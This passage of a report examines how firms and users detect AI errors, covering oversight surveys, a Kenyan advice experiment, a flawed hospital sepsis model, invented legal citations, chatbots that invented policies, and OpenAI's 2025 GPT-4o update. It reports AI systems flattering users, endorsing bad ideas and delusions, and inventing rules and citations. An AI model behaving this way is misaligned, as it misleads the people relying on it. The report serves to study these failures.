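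DSIT's researchers also held longer interviews with 100 of the businesses, including some that did not use AI. Most said that a human check was critically important and that somebody always reviewed the outputs, usually the person who had requested them. Only a few firms had a set procedure, typically a checklist. One very small firm that used ChatGPT to write blog posts expected whoever generated a post to know the subject well enough to proofread it. This rule is sensible for catching invented facts but less useful against sycophancy, because the output favours the opinions of the only person checking it.

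Some firms did not check at all. They tended to use AI rarely or to have started recently, and often saw no need to check ChatGPT's output. A small construction firm that used Copilot and ChatGPT about once a month did not monitor either. A manager at a large firm, which used ChatGPT mainly to save time, said, "There is no oversight required." Occasional use means fewer errors in total, but these users also have the least experience of how the tools go wrong.

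### Choosing a tool by trying it

Firms could also check for faults before they rely on a system. Among those using AI to process or generate text, 71% had bought a ready-made product, 14% had developed or adapted one themselves and 9% had paid someone else to develop one. Many told DSIT that they lacked the knowledge to build their own. Very small and small firms often chose tools by trial and error, and an interviewee at one very small London firm described its decisions as "completely ad-hoc and arbitrary". Larger firms were more likely to analyse the return on their investment, but that doesn't necessarily test whether the outputs are true.

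An informal trial is a good way to find out whether a tool saves time, but it is unlikely to reveal a rare fault, because a couple of dozen outputs may well not include one.

Many small firms also have no paid supplier to ask about a fault. In DSIT's survey, 27% of the firms using AI had spent nothing on it in 2024, perhaps because they used free tools or features already built into other software. The ONS found in June 2026 that free software was the most common way to adopt AI in retail and in accommodation and food, which would include the furniture shop and the café.

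### What one respondent can know

DSIT interviewed only the person responsible for technology at each firm. That person could not report on AI tools that staff used without telling anyone, and had some reason to describe the firm as careful. The survey excluded sole traders and firms with fewer than five employees.

A single respondent can probably report more reliably on a small firm than on a large one, because the owner of a six-person shop can see most of what happens there. The ONS found that larger businesses were much more likely to be unsure how extensively they used AI and how many of their employees used it.

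The figures also describe early 2025, when fewer firms used AI. The Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade's *Artificial intelligence adoption research 2026* (2026) covers the same topics again, including human oversight, based on 3,503 interviews between January and April 2026.

### What employees admit to

*Trust, attitudes and use of artificial intelligence* (Gillespie, Lockey and colleagues, 2025), a study by the University of Melbourne and the accountancy firm KPMG, surveyed more than 48,000 people in 47 countries. Of the employees who used AI at work, 66% said they had relied on its output without evaluating it. The survey was anonymous, but some people may still have been reluctant to admit this, so the true share could be higher.

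This finding and the 67% of British firms that reported significant input or checking can both be true, because the 66% includes anyone who had ever skipped the evaluation, and 24% of employees said they did so rarely. A bookkeeper who checks 95 outputs out of 100 would count towards the 66%, even at a firm that checks a lot. The 42% who skipped it sometimes or more often are more worrying. On average, only about half of employees said they regularly engaged critically with AI, for example by verifying its output before using it.

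More than half (56%) said they had made mistakes in their work because of AI. It is encouraging that people eventually noticed these mistakes, but the figure leaves out any that nobody found. Trust in AI at work fell between 2022 and 2024 in 10 of the 17 countries with comparable data. Gillespie and colleagues think employees had probably come across hallucinations and errors and adjusted their expectations. If so, ordinary users learn from the faults they see, although the survey did not test that explanation.

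Two other results suggest that colleagues often don't get a chance to catch an error. First, 57% of employees had concealed their use of AI, for example by presenting its work as their own. An owner who reads AI-drafted supplier contracts differently needs to know which ones an AI drafted. Second, 48% at least sometimes used AI instead of involving other people in their work. Readers in the experiments were good at spotting sycophancy in another person's conversation when they had specific questions to answer, but colleagues can only do this if they see the conversation.

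Gillespie and colleagues also found that AI literacy was the strongest predictor of critical engagement with AI, with a coefficient of 0.41 in their statistical model. Trust in AI came next, at −0.24, meaning that people who trusted it more were less critical. Having workplace rules and oversight for AI had a smaller positive association (0.11), and having experienced negative effects of AI at work had a very small one (0.06). These results rely on self-reports, and people who feel knowledgeable about AI may also like to think of themselves as critical. In the experiments, which counted the errors people caught, technical knowledge helped much less consistently, so literacy may do more to make people check AI output than to help them find the errors in it.

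Written rules don't guarantee that staff will use AI properly either. About two in five employees said their organisation had a policy or guidance on generative AI, and nearly one in five didn't know. Behaviour such as uploading sensitive company information to public AI tools was most common where the employer had banned generative AI (67%), and more common where there was a policy (56%) than where there was none (33%). The policies probably didn't cause the difference. Employers may write rules because staff are already misusing the tools, and people who know the rules are more aware of breaking them. Still, a small firm that adopts a policy of checking everything can't assume that its staff will follow it.

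The results cover employers of all sizes, so they may not describe small firms well. The survey ran between November 2024 and January 2025, according to TechInformed. Models have improved a great deal since then, which could have made employees less inclined to check.

### Few firms keep a record of problems

Writing down each fault helps a firm notice when it recurs. If an AI system invents a returns policy, for example, the error looks like a one-off until a second customer mentions it.

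Most organisations have no process for recording problems with their AI tools. BSI, the UK's national standards body, polled more than 850 business leaders in seven countries in August 2025. According to *Firms 'sleepwalking' into AI crisis as confidence outpaces prep* (2025), 32% said their organisation had a process for logging problems or inaccuracies with AI tools, and 29% said it had one for managing AI incidents. Yet 57% believed their whole organisation had the skills to use AI effectively in daily work, so many of them must have held this view without a process for logging problems.

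The answers from the different surveys look like this together:

| Practice | Share reporting it | Who answered |
|---|---|---|
| At least some human input or checking | 84% | UK firms using AI (DSIT) |
| Regular monitoring of AI systems | 52% | Employees in advanced economies whose employers actively use AI (Gillespie and colleagues) |
| Formal assessment of AI performance | 35% | Business leaders (BSI) |
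| A process for logging problems | 32% | Business leaders (BSI) |
| A process for managing AI incidents | 29% | Business leaders (BSI) |
| Monitoring of employees' AI use | 24% | Business leaders (BSI) |

These groups are too different to compare exactly, but the shares fall as the questions become more specific. The gap between the second and third rows may itself be a problem, because employees who believe somebody is monitoring the system have less reason to report a fault, and in many organisations it may be that nobody is monitoring it.

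Small firms appear to have fewer formal arrangements. BSI's *The rise of AI accountability* (2026) reports that 16% of small and medium-sized firms have an AI governance programme, compared with 34% of large ones. The source of these figures is unclear, because a footnote credits them to another company's survey but the 34% matches BSI's own poll. A gap in that direction is plausible, but it may matter less than it looks, because in a shop with four staff everyone may hear about a chatbot's mistake the same day without a formal incident process. Such a shop would still lack a count, so the owner might remember that the assistant usually recommends Supplier A, but probably not whether it did so 10 or 14 times out of 20.

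BSI sells certification and training in AI management, so it benefits when firms worry about these gaps. In its polls, the share of leaders reporting formal processes for AI use rose from 15% in February 2025 to 47% in August. Practice is unlikely to have changed that much in six months, and some of the rise could come from differences between the two polls.

BSI's more recent *Human by Design* (November 2026) reports that 75% of organisations had an AI failure in the last year and that 38% have an AI governance programme. Without a definition of failure, the 75% figure is weak evidence about subtle misbehaviour, since a chatbot going offline for an afternoon could count. It suggests that most organisations notice some kinds of failure, presumably the obvious ones first.

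Small firms' computer security practices give an idea of how they treat other faults that are hard to see. *Empowering SMEs in the age of AI* (Bianchini, Lasheras Sancho and Larraín Aylwin, 2026) reports an OECD survey of 2,018 small and medium-sized firms in 12 countries. Nearly half (46%) had no security measures or only minimal ones, although 22% had already experienced a breach. Only a small minority regularly reviewed who had access to their systems, trained staff in security or paid for outside audits. The sample was not representative. The firms surveyed already traded or worked through online platforms, so small firms in general may well do less. Owners have heard about hacking for decades, and it seems unlikely that they check their AI systems more carefully than their computer security.

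### Using AI for work that nobody in the firm can do

Many firms use AI because they lack a skill. In late 2024 the OECD surveyed a representative sample of more than 5,000 small and medium-sized firms in seven countries. *Generative AI and the SME Workforce* reports that 31% of them used generative AI. Among the users that had experienced a skill gap, 39% said AI had helped compensate for it.

This is one of AI's main benefits for a small firm, but it is also where the firm is least able to recognise an error. In the same survey, 14% of firms said generative AI had made them less reliant on outside contractors. Using contractors less saves money, but it can remove the one person who would have noticed a mistake. The accountants in Dext's survey could report their clients' VAT errors only because those clients still had an accountant.

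A third or fewer of the firms using generative AI were training staff, setting internal guidelines or researching the legal issues. Bianchini and colleagues found that when firms needed digital skills, 32% searched the internet, 29% hired consultants, 24% asked people they knew and 21% used generative AI. If a firm asked a chatbot how to check a chatbot, the advice could be good, but the firm would be relying on the kind of tool it wanted to check.

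How serious this is depends on what firms use AI for. Among the British firms that used AI or planned to, 72% named marketing, 72% administration, 29% finance and 16% legal work. Bianchini and colleagues classed 76% of the AI users in their sample as novices, meaning they used simple ready-made tools for isolated tasks. For now, much of the AI output in small firms is probably promotional text and routine emails that the owner can judge. The risk grows if firms satisfied with the emails start using AI for tax and contracts.

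### When researchers measured the results

Surveys cannot show whether owners tell good advice from bad, but a field experiment in Kenya comes closer. In *The Uneven Impact of Generative Artificial Intelligence on Entrepreneurial Performance*, Otis and colleagues gave randomly selected small-business owners access to a GPT-4-based AI adviser, then compared their revenues and profits with those of owners without it.

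The researchers could not detect an average effect from the AI adviser. However, businesses that had been doing badly beforehand did nearly 10% worse because of it, while those that had been doing well may have done over 15% better. The tendency of struggling businesses to recover and successful ones to slip back can't explain this result, because it would also have affected the owners who had no adviser.

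The difference between the successful owners and the rest appeared to come from which pieces of advice they chose to act on. Otis and colleagues found no sign that the successful owners had asked better questions or received better answers.

Suppose two café owners ask an AI assistant how to increase profits, and it gives both the same list, which includes cutting prices, advertising and opening earlier. Each suggestion makes sense for some cafés. The first owner opens earlier, knowing that the margin on coffee is too thin for a price cut and that commuters pass the door at half past six. The second cuts prices because that is the quickest thing to try. A fact-check would not have helped either owner, because nothing on the list was false.

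The experiment therefore supports the view that owners can filter AI advice largely by using knowledge of their own trade. The successful owners did not need training in machine learning to choose well. The experiment also suggests that this ability varies among owners, and that those who most need advice may be the worst at telling good advice from bad.

Struggling owners may also choose badly for reasons other than failing to recognise bad advice. They might recognise that a suggestion is risky and try it anyway out of desperation, or know which suggestion is best and be unable to afford it. The separate estimates for the two groups, particularly the gain for high performers, are also less certain than a single estimate for everyone would be.

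The experiment shows how owners handled ordinary advice of mixed usefulness from an adviser that wasn't built to mislead them. An owner who is good at that might still miss a hidden promotion or a flattering omission. GPT-4 dates from 2023, and a current model would probably give better advice and might ask about the café's margins before suggesting a price cut, which should leave owners with fewer bad suggestions to choose from. But its advice would also depend on owners describing their businesses accurately, which low performers may find harder.

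The low performers would have had great difficulty discovering the harm themselves. The researchers could see a 10% loss because they had a comparison group, but an owner has only the shop's own takings, which go up and down anyway. An owner could tell from these that a new menu was disastrous, but would rarely notice that advice was slightly wrong. Suppose a café's weekly takings typically vary by about 15% around their average. To have an 80% chance of detecting a 10% drop, with a 5% risk of a false alarm, the owner would need about 35 weeks of figures from before taking the advice and 35 from after. Even then, the season, a new competitor or roadworks outside could account for the change.

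### Hospitals have better data and still miss faults

Hospitals have far more money and expertise than a furniture shop, and they keep detailed records of what happened to each patient. They also buy much of their AI ready-made. *Current Use And Evaluation Of Artificial Intelligence And Predictive Models In US Hospitals* (Nong, Adler-Milstein and colleagues, 2025) used a 2023 national survey to measure how many hospitals test it. About 65% of hospitals used predictive models, which estimate, for example, a patient's risk of becoming seriously ill. Of those hospitals, 79% used models from their electronic health record supplier.

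About 61% of the hospitals using such models had tested them for accuracy on data from their own health system, and 44% had done so for bias. Hospitals were more likely to run local tests if they had high operating margins, belonged to a larger health system or developed their own models. So testing depends on resources even among hospitals, which are all much larger than a small firm such as a café. The survey did not measure the quality of the tests.

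Epic, a leading American supplier of health records software, provided a model for predicting sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Hundreds of hospitals had adopted it. *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model in Hospitalized Patients* (Wong, Otles and colleagues, 2021) tested the model by checking its scores against the records of 38,455 hospital stays at the University of Michigan's medical centre. Sepsis occurred in 2,552 of them.

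At the alert level the researchers examined, the model missed 67% of sepsis cases. It flagged 6,971 hospital stays, and only 12% of those flags were correct. Alerts would have been most useful for patients with sepsis whose doctors had not given them antibiotics promptly, but the model flagged only 183 of them. The researchers also calculated that the model would score a random patient with sepsis above a random patient without it 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing and the 76% to 83% that Epic had reported.

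Doctors and nurses at hundreds of hospitals had been looking at these scores, and many must have noticed false alarms. But a false alarm on one patient doesn't reveal how often the model is wrong, and a missed case produces no alert to question. Measuring the problem required a systematic comparison of scores with outcomes. A small firm could do something similar with its chatbot only if it knew the right answer for each conversation. A list of 30 questions with known answers makes this possible on a small scale.

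Epic objected that the study had not allowed for the tuning that hospitals should do before they use the model. That may be fair, but it means that the product's performance depended on work by the customer, and many of the hospitals in the 2023 survey had not tested their models locally. The health news site STAT reported that Epic released a revised version in 2022 and recommended that hospitals first train it on their own patients' data. The outside test preceded this change and may have contributed to it, which would mean that it helped change the product for customers who had never tested anything.

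Further work at Michigan found a subtler weakness in the sepsis model. In *Evaluation of Sepsis Prediction Models before Onset of Treatment*, Kamran and colleagues (2024) counted only the scores the model gave before doctors acted on a suspicion of sepsis, for example by ordering a blood culture. Those scores predicted sepsis about as well as chance. Some of the model's apparent skill had probably come from data that reflected the doctors' suspicions, such as the tests they had ordered. A doctor who saw a high score after ordering those tests could easily have mistaken it for independent confirmation.

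## Who discovered the fabrications that became public

The Michigan researchers could measure how often Epic's model was wrong because they could compare its predictions with patient records. Anyone can make a similar check when a lawyer cites a case that an AI invented, because a search will show that the case doesn't exist. Many of the lawyers who get caught work alone or in very small firms, so court filings are the best record of AI fabrications at small firms.

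### Small firms in the court record

In 2025, Damien Charlotin, a lawyer and researcher at HEC Paris, began compiling *AI Hallucination Cases*, a database that mostly covers decisions in which a court found or implied that someone had relied on invented material. It held 2,334 cases by late November 2026 (Robert, 2026, *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings*). Most involve people representing themselves. Vaquill (2026), a legal data company, counted 1,492 American entries in October, of which 885 involved people without a lawyer and 587 involved lawyers.

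*Who's Submitting AI-Tainted Filings in Court?* (2025), by Riana Pfefferkorn of Stanford, covers 114 American cases from June 2023 to October 2025, involving 129 firms. Solo practices made up 50.4% of the firms, and another 39.5% had 2 to 25 lawyers. Eleven had more than 25 lawyers, and the other two were government bodies. The database does not record firm size, so Pfefferkorn relied on firms' websites and directories and sometimes had to guess that a lawyer worked alone. The closest thing to an update is a remark in Law360's *Small Law AI Use Isn't Translating Into Revenue, Report Says* that small firms accounted for most of at least 160 court orders in 2025.

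The 90% figure is hard to interpret without knowing how common small firms are. The Texas Real Estate Research Center (2024) reports figures for law firms in Texas. Three other sources count lawyers rather than firms: Carson and Park's *The Lawyer Statistical Report*, for the whole country in 2005; the State Bar of California's *Where Do California Attorneys Work?* (2019); and the State Bar of Michigan, which gives separate figures for litigation. The table shows shares calculated from these figures.

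| Group | Solo | Solo and small firms together |
|---|---|---|
| Firms in Pfefferkorn's sample | 50% | 90% (up to 25 lawyers) |
| Texas law firms | 64% | 88% (fewer than 5 employees) |
| US lawyers in private practice, 2005 | 49% | 62% (up to 5 lawyers) |
| California lawyers in private practice, 2019 | 36% | 63% (up to 10 lawyers), 76% (up to 50) |
| Michigan litigators in private practice, 2025 | 12% | 44% (up to 20 lawyers) |

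If California is typical of the country, practices of up to 25 lawyers appeared in Pfefferkorn's sample roughly three to six times as often per lawyer as larger firms did. Between 63% and 76% of California's private practitioners work in practices of that size. The gap looks wider still for Michigan's litigators, although the Michigan list covers only 2,289 people and may not be typical. Small practices are not over-represented by number of firms, since single-person firms are a smaller share of the sample than of Texas law firms. But the share of lawyers is a fairer comparison, because a firm of 1,000 lawyers files far more documents than a solo practitioner. The best comparison would be with each group's share of court filings, which none of these sources gives.

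So small firms seem to have more than their share of public fabrications, though the excess is much smaller than 90% suggests. One likely reason is how they use AI. In a survey described in Law360's article, Clio, which sells software to law firms, found that 71% of solo practitioners and 75% of small firms use AI for legal work, mostly general-purpose tools such as ChatGPT. Most have no formal policy on it, while more than 75% of firms with over 200 employees have one. Pfefferkorn also notes that in many of the cases the lawyer did not understand that AI tools can be wrong. Those lawyers could have recognised a fake case by looking it up, but saw no reason to.

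A solo practitioner may also sign work that someone else drafted. One in Pfefferkorn's sample admitted citing fake AI-generated cases in a disability benefits dispute and blamed a lawyer assigned to prepare the brief (Cronkite News, 2025).

Small firms may also get caught more often than large ones for the same mistakes. The lawyer at fault represented the plaintiff in 56% of Pfefferkorn's cases and the defendant in 31%. A solo practitioner suing a company will often face a larger firm, with a paid legal database and junior staff to check every citation. If the opponent is also a solo practitioner, both may miss a fake citation.

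### The errors that firms caught themselves

An opponent or the court raised the problem in every case in the sample, so the sample can't show how many firms caught their own errors. Suppose AI tools put fake cases into drafts at 1,000 small firms, and 950 notice and delete them. The courts would see 50 bad filings. They would also see 50 if only 60 firms had received fake cases and 10 had noticed.

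A rough calculation suggests that lawyers do remove many fabricated citations. In *Who Checks the Citations?*, Liu, Stammbach and Henderson (2026) asked eight ChatGPT models released up to late 2025 to write legal documents like those that had caused trouble in court. The newest, GPT-5.1, invented or mislabelled 6.57% of its citations. The models averaged about 11 citations per document. If these errors were independent, about half of such documents would contain at least one. Errors probably cluster, so the true share may be lower, but it would still be large.

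Courts catch few lawyers compared with the number who use AI. In a 2026 survey that Law360 cites, 70% of attorneys at law firms said they used AI at least once a week, which must be hundreds of thousands of people. Yet Vaquill counted only 361 American entries involving lawyers from January to early October 2026. Charlotin told Robert, "I don't think there are that many cases, all things considered." Many lawyers use AI for tasks other than finding cases or have tools that search real cases, and opponents and courts miss some fakes. But part of the difference is very likely due to lawyers checking their own drafts.

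Courts miss some errors. Liu and colleagues ran an AI checker on state supreme court briefs filed before language models existed, and it found several citation errors that presumably nobody had noticed at the time.

A lawyer can also notice a fabrication and hide it. Vaquill describes a 2023 Colorado disciplinary case in which a lawyer discovered the problem before a hearing, did not tell the court, and then falsely blamed an intern. The lawyer had detected the fabrication without help, but it became public only because the concealment failed. In two later cases, appeals courts wrote that they might well have imposed lighter penalties if the lawyers had been more candid. Lawyers therefore have some reason to report errors they have already filed, a reason that a shop owner correcting a chatbot usually lacks.

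### Why courts are good at exposing invented cases

Courts combine three conditions that rarely occur together elsewhere. The first is that the opponent has a motive to check. Law360's *Atty With False AI Citation Filings Ordered To Pay $39K* describes a 2026 case in which a lawyer had filed false citations. A New York judge ended the case by ruling against that lawyer's side, and ordered the lawyer to pay nearly $39,000 to the lawyers who had uncovered them. Few customers of a furniture shop could gain as much from checking a chatbot's answer.

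Second, a citation is easy to look up. *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) describes a free tool, run by the non-profit Free Law Project, that takes anyone to the case behind a citation, if there is one. Third, the judge writes down what happened. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports that in November 2026 a Delaware judge fined two lawyers $3,000 each after the court itself discovered invented authorities in a brief from the year before. Without the judge's finding, only the lawyers involved would have known about the mistake.

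Even this system works best on the crudest errors. Hicks points out that the free tool catches citations to cases that don't exist, but only a careful reading reveals that a real case doesn't support the argument. If an AI drops a strong argument or concedes a point unnecessarily, it takes a lawyer who knows the client and the case to catch it. The opponent has no reason to complain about a concession. A weak argument in a brief can therefore go unnoticed, much like the missing warning about rent in the furniture shop's business plan.

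This makes it hard to interpret the recent fall in Charlotin's counts. Robert gives 462 cases for the first quarter of 2026, 435 for the second and 376 for the third. Charlotin attributes the fall largely to better AI models and tools, which is plausible. Liu and colleagues found no steady decline across models, but the newest model they tested is now a year old. Lawyers may also be checking more, or the errors may be taking forms that are harder to find.

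Part of the fall may also disappear as Charlotin adds older decisions to the database. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) reported about 712 decisions in it on 29 December 2025. If Robert's quarterly figures go by the date of the decision, about 940 of today's entries date from before 2026, so more than 200 were added after that count. Some decisions from the most recent quarters have probably yet to be added too.

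A firm that is told about a fabrication may still fail to fix it. Masnick, who writes for the technology blog Techdirt, reported in June 2026 that lawyers for an American campaign group had filed a corrected brief containing more fake cases. In another case, a lawyer learned that the quotations in a filing did not exist and removed the quotation marks, but left the false account of the cases in place. *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case*, by Brinsa, reports that this lawyer chaired the firm's AI subcommittee and that the firm had trained more than 200 employees. Evidently, a larger firm with training and a policy can miss the same errors as a solo practitioner.

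Some other parts of a small firm's work share one or two of these advantages. If an AI invents a VAT rule, the tax authority has a motive to check it and the real rule to compare it with, but does not normally publish its findings about individual shops. If a café owner sends a landlord a letter citing an imaginary clause in the lease, the landlord will probably check the lease, but the dispute will usually end in private. A customer who wants a refund has a motive to check the shop's policy, but may need the shop to say what it is. A marketing post or a plan for a second branch may have no opponent, nothing to look up and no record.

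### Four cases outside the law firms

Businesses and public bodies have also had some well-known fabrications. In the Air Canada case, the error came to light when Moffatt claimed a bereavement refund. Staff knew the real policy all along, but the airline did not admit that the chatbot had been misleading until about three months after the chat.

Air Canada said it had noted the problem so it could update the chatbot, but refused the refund. It argued before the tribunal that it was not liable for what the chatbot had said. The tribunal disagreed in February 2024 and awarded Moffatt about C$812, including interest and fees. The airline later had to disable the chatbot, according to Foley & Lardner's *AI Hallucinations are Creating Real-World Risks for Businesses*. If the airline had paid the refund, the case would probably never have become public.

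The case of New York City's MyCity chatbot is closer to a small firm's situation, because the city launched it in October 2023 to answer business owners' questions. Journalists at The Markup, a non-profit news site, tested it and reported in March 2024 that it was telling businesses to break the law. For example, it said employers could take a share of their workers' tips and shops could refuse cash. The city kept the chatbot online and strengthened its warnings.

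Some business owners may have spotted wrong answers earlier, but the journalists made the problem public. They asked the chatbot about rules they could look up, which an owner with a list of known answers could also do. The owners who most needed the chatbot were the least likely to test it this way, since someone who already knows the law on tips has no need to ask. An owner who followed the wrong advice might have learned of the error only from a fine or an employee's complaint.

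Cursor, a program for writing code, had a similar problem with its AI support assistant in April 2025. Some users were logged out when they switched computers. One emailed support, and the assistant replied that a subscription covered only one device. Ars Technica reported that the user posted this on Reddit and that others began cancelling their subscriptions. Within hours, the company replied that no such policy existed. A co-founder apologised, and the company refunded the user and began labelling AI-written support emails.

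The customers in this case disliked the policy but did not realise the assistant had invented it. They believed the assistant, so they cancelled. The staff recognised the error at once, but only after the complaint had spread in public. If the assistant had invented something harmless, or something generous that nobody tried to claim, the customers would have had no reason to complain and the staff might never have noticed the error.

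In Deloitte's case, neither the firm nor the government department that paid for its report caught the errors before publication. The Australian government published the A$439,000 report, on computer systems that penalise welfare recipients, in July 2025. Cole's *Why do AI models hallucinate?* recounts that it included invented quotations from a judge, whose name it misspelled, and cited academic papers that didn't exist. Chris Rudge, a researcher in health and welfare law at the University of Sydney, noticed a book attributed to a colleague who had never written it and alerted the press, which reported the errors in August. Deloitte corrected the report, disclosed that it had used AI, and agreed in October to refund part of the fee.

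Rudge needed to know the colleague's field, but not how the AI worked. A small firm that commissions a report from a consultant is in the department's position, except that an academic is less likely to read the report, because a consultant's report for a café, for example, is unlikely to go online.

Firms continued to publish reports with faulty citations in 2026. Cole writes that KPMG withdrew one in June after an outside analysis found that only 5 of its 45 citations checked out. EY had withdrawn another in May, in which 16 of the 27 citations were fabricated, misattributed or broken. Checking three citations picked at random would have revealed a problem in KPMG's report more than 99% of the time, and in EY's about 94% of the time. This check requires no expertise in AI, and a small firm could run it on a report it had bought.

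### Who noticed first

The table lists who first exposed each fabrication. At Air Canada and Cursor, customers exposed the errors by complaining, and company staff then confirmed them.

| Discoverer | Case | What gave it away |
|---|---|---|
| Customer | Air Canada, Cursor | A refused refund, an unwelcome rule |
| Opponent | New York lawyer (2026) | False citations |
| Court | Delaware brief (2026) | Authorities that did not exist |
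| Journalist | MyCity | Advice that contradicted the law |
| Outside expert or analyst | Deloitte, KPMG (2026) | A book nobody had written, citations that did not check out |
| Own staff | Colorado lawyer (2023) | Found before a hearing, then concealed |

Outsiders found most of the fabrications in the table, but this is very weak evidence of how often staff notice fabrications. When staff catch an error in a draft, it usually harms no one and causes no dispute, so journalists have nothing to report.

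Some outsiders' discoveries are also more likely to become public than others'. Journalists publish what they find, and an opponent in court who finds a fake citation tells the judge. Customers probably discover far more fabrications than the table suggests, because a refund usually ends the matter privately. The press is also more likely to cover a fabrication involving an airline, a city government or a large consultancy than one involving a furniture shop.

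The people in the table noticed the fabrications without access to the model's internal workings. They had a reason to look, as the opposing lawyers did, or knew enough to be suspicious, as Rudge did. The furniture shop's owner has both the reason and the knowledge when a customer asks for a refund under a 60-day policy that the shop never had, but an owner reading a confidently worded explanation of employment law may have neither.

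## What users complain about, and what providers learn from it

Few people who catch an AI in a mistake end up in court or talk to a journalist, but some complain on a forum, leave a one-star review or press a thumbs-down button. Their complaints therefore record mistakes that don't appear in court files or newspapers.

### How Reddit users noticed flattery

For *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026), Kazi Noshin and two colleagues searched r/ChatGPT, a Reddit forum with 11.2 million members, for discussions of sycophancy between July and December 2025. They used 73 search terms because many people complain about flattery without knowing the word "sycophancy". They found 3,600 posts and 140,416 comments from 54,014 people.

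The most obvious clue was stock praise, such as "Perfect" or "Fantastic" at the start of an answer, even when the question was ordinary. Other users tested ChatGPT on things they already knew, such as the quality of their own writing. Some gave the same prompt to Claude or Gemini and got criticism where ChatGPT had offered praise. Others rephrased a question and saw the answer change to suit them.

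One start-up founder who relied heavily on ChatGPT noticed that it approved every suggestion. The founder then deliberately gave it weak business logic and bad ideas, and it supported those too. A café owner could run the same test by proposing to double the price of coffee and close on Saturdays, although a borderline plan would be a better test.

These accounts are good evidence that some users detect sycophancy, but not of how often they do. The researchers searched for people discussing it, and someone who believed the praise had no reason to post about it. Dividing the 54,014 people by the forum's membership would not give the rate either, because they include everyone who commented under a matching post, even those who liked the flattery. The paper estimates that 9.46% of the discussions expressed serious concern about sycophancy and 9.96% expressed positive feelings, but these figures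 come from counting words on a list.

Some users may also have misinterpreted what they saw. One noticed ChatGPT contradicting itself about dental care and cars, and concluded that it was built to agree with people. That may be right, but a model's answers also vary by chance, which could explain the contradictions.

What users did next matters more to a provider. Noshin and colleagues describe people who told ChatGPT to be more critical, skipped over the compliments, switched to another chatbot or stopped using AI for personal matters. Their list of responses does not include reporting the problem to OpenAI. Many users believed that OpenAI had made ChatGPT agreeable on purpose to keep them using it, and someone who believes that has little reason to report it as a fault. The founder switched to Grok, a competing chatbot, which may have solved the founder's problem, but OpenAI learns very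 little from a lost customer about what went wrong.

### App reviews that report invented facts

*My AI is Lying to Me* (Massenon, Gambo and colleagues, 2025) searched about 3 million reviews of 90 AI apps, written between 2022 and 2024, for reports of hallucinations. About 350,000 reviews mentioned an AI feature, and about 20,000 of those also contained phrases such as "made up" or "wrong info". The researchers read 1,000 of these and confirmed that 350 reported a hallucination, broadly defined to include nonsense and malformed images.

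The paper puts the prevalence at 1.75% by dividing the 350 genuine reports of hallucination it found by 20,000 reviews. But only 1,000 of those reviews were read, so this assumes that none of the other 19,000 reported a hallucination. The paper describes the 1,000 both as a random sample and as the reviews that its software ranked most promising. If they were a random sample, about 35% of the 20,000 would be genuine reports, or 7,000. If the software chose them, the true number is probably between 350 and 7,000, which is 0.01% to 0.23% of all the reviews, or 0.1% to 2% of those that mentioned AI. Reports that used none of the expected phrases would add to this.

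These small shares are weak evidence of how often the apps were wrong, because most people never write a review and those who do may care more about crashes or the price.

Users most often described the faults with everyday words like "wrong", "incorrect" and "false". Factual mistakes made up 38% of the confirmed reports, nonsense 25% and fabricated information 15%. The researchers confirmed only about 50 reports of fabrication in a collection of 3 million reviews. One was about a recipe app that invented a spice called "solar-salt". Anyone who cooks might question that, but users are less likely to recognise an invented tax rule and complain about it in a review.

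Reviews that reported hallucinations averaged 1.8 stars, compared with 3.5 for other reviews that mentioned AI. The real gap may be smaller, because the ranking software favoured angry reviews with low ratings.

Even a correct complaint may not help an engineer much. One reviewer wrote that a chatbot had given "completely wrong historical dates" but did not say which dates or what the question was. App reviews also go to the company that made the app, which may not have built the model.

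Reviews of business software mention accuracy more often. G2, a marketplace that collects such reviews, counted accuracy complaints in 22 of 248 reviews of Google's Gemini, or 8.9%. People who use AI for work may check it more carefully, or may write more detailed reviews. G2 also reports that these complaints have fallen from 59 since early 2025, though that could be because there were fewer reviews.

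*Towards Trustworthy AI* (2025) examined the risks that chatbot users reported and classed 58% of them as problems of validity and reliability. This category includes invented facts, but also inconsistent performance and misunderstood requests, which users can notice without checking facts.

### The flattering update of April 2025

Complaints are most useful when a model changes suddenly for everyone, as when an OpenAI update made GPT-4o sycophantic. GPT-4o was the default model in ChatGPT at the time.

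The update combined several changes meant to make better use of user feedback, memory and recent data. One added users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to the reward signals used in training. Each change had looked beneficial by itself, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. In its first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI said it had focused too much on short-term feedback.

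OpenAI had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for some time, but did not specifically ask its expert testers to look for it. Some testers were more concerned about the change in tone and style. OpenAI trusted the good results from its trial users over a few testers' doubts, a decision it later described as "the wrong call".

After the rollout began on Thursday 24 April, complaints spread quickly. VentureBeat (2025) describes widespread reports that ChatGPT had become excessively flattering and was even supporting delusions and destructive ideas. Late on Sunday, OpenAI changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. On Monday it began a full rollback, which took about 24 hours.

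Users liked the model in the test and then complained about it, possibly because the test relied on averages, which can hide a strong reaction from a few people. If 98% of users slightly prefer the new version and 2% find it disturbing, the average rating could still go up. But ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, so 2% would be 10 million people. Some of them would post screenshots, which would show everyone else what to look for.

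A café owner who used ChatGPT that week could benefit from the rollback without noticing anything. But if, on the Saturday, ChatGPT had praised the owner's plan to open a second branch, the rollback would not have corrected that advice. The owner would have had to hear about the problem and realise that it might have affected the plan.

The rollback also restored the previous version's level of sycophancy, which was not necessarily low. Users were still complaining in the Reddit discussions that Noshin and colleagues studied, which date from July 2025 onwards, after OpenAI had said it was adding sycophancy tests to its release process.

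### Claude's faults in 2025 and 2026

Anthropic took longer to find some less obvious faults. *A Postmortem of Three Recent Issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes three technical faults that overlapped that August and September. They lowered the quality of Claude's answers without making them flattering or slanted, but many of the bad answers presumably looked normal.

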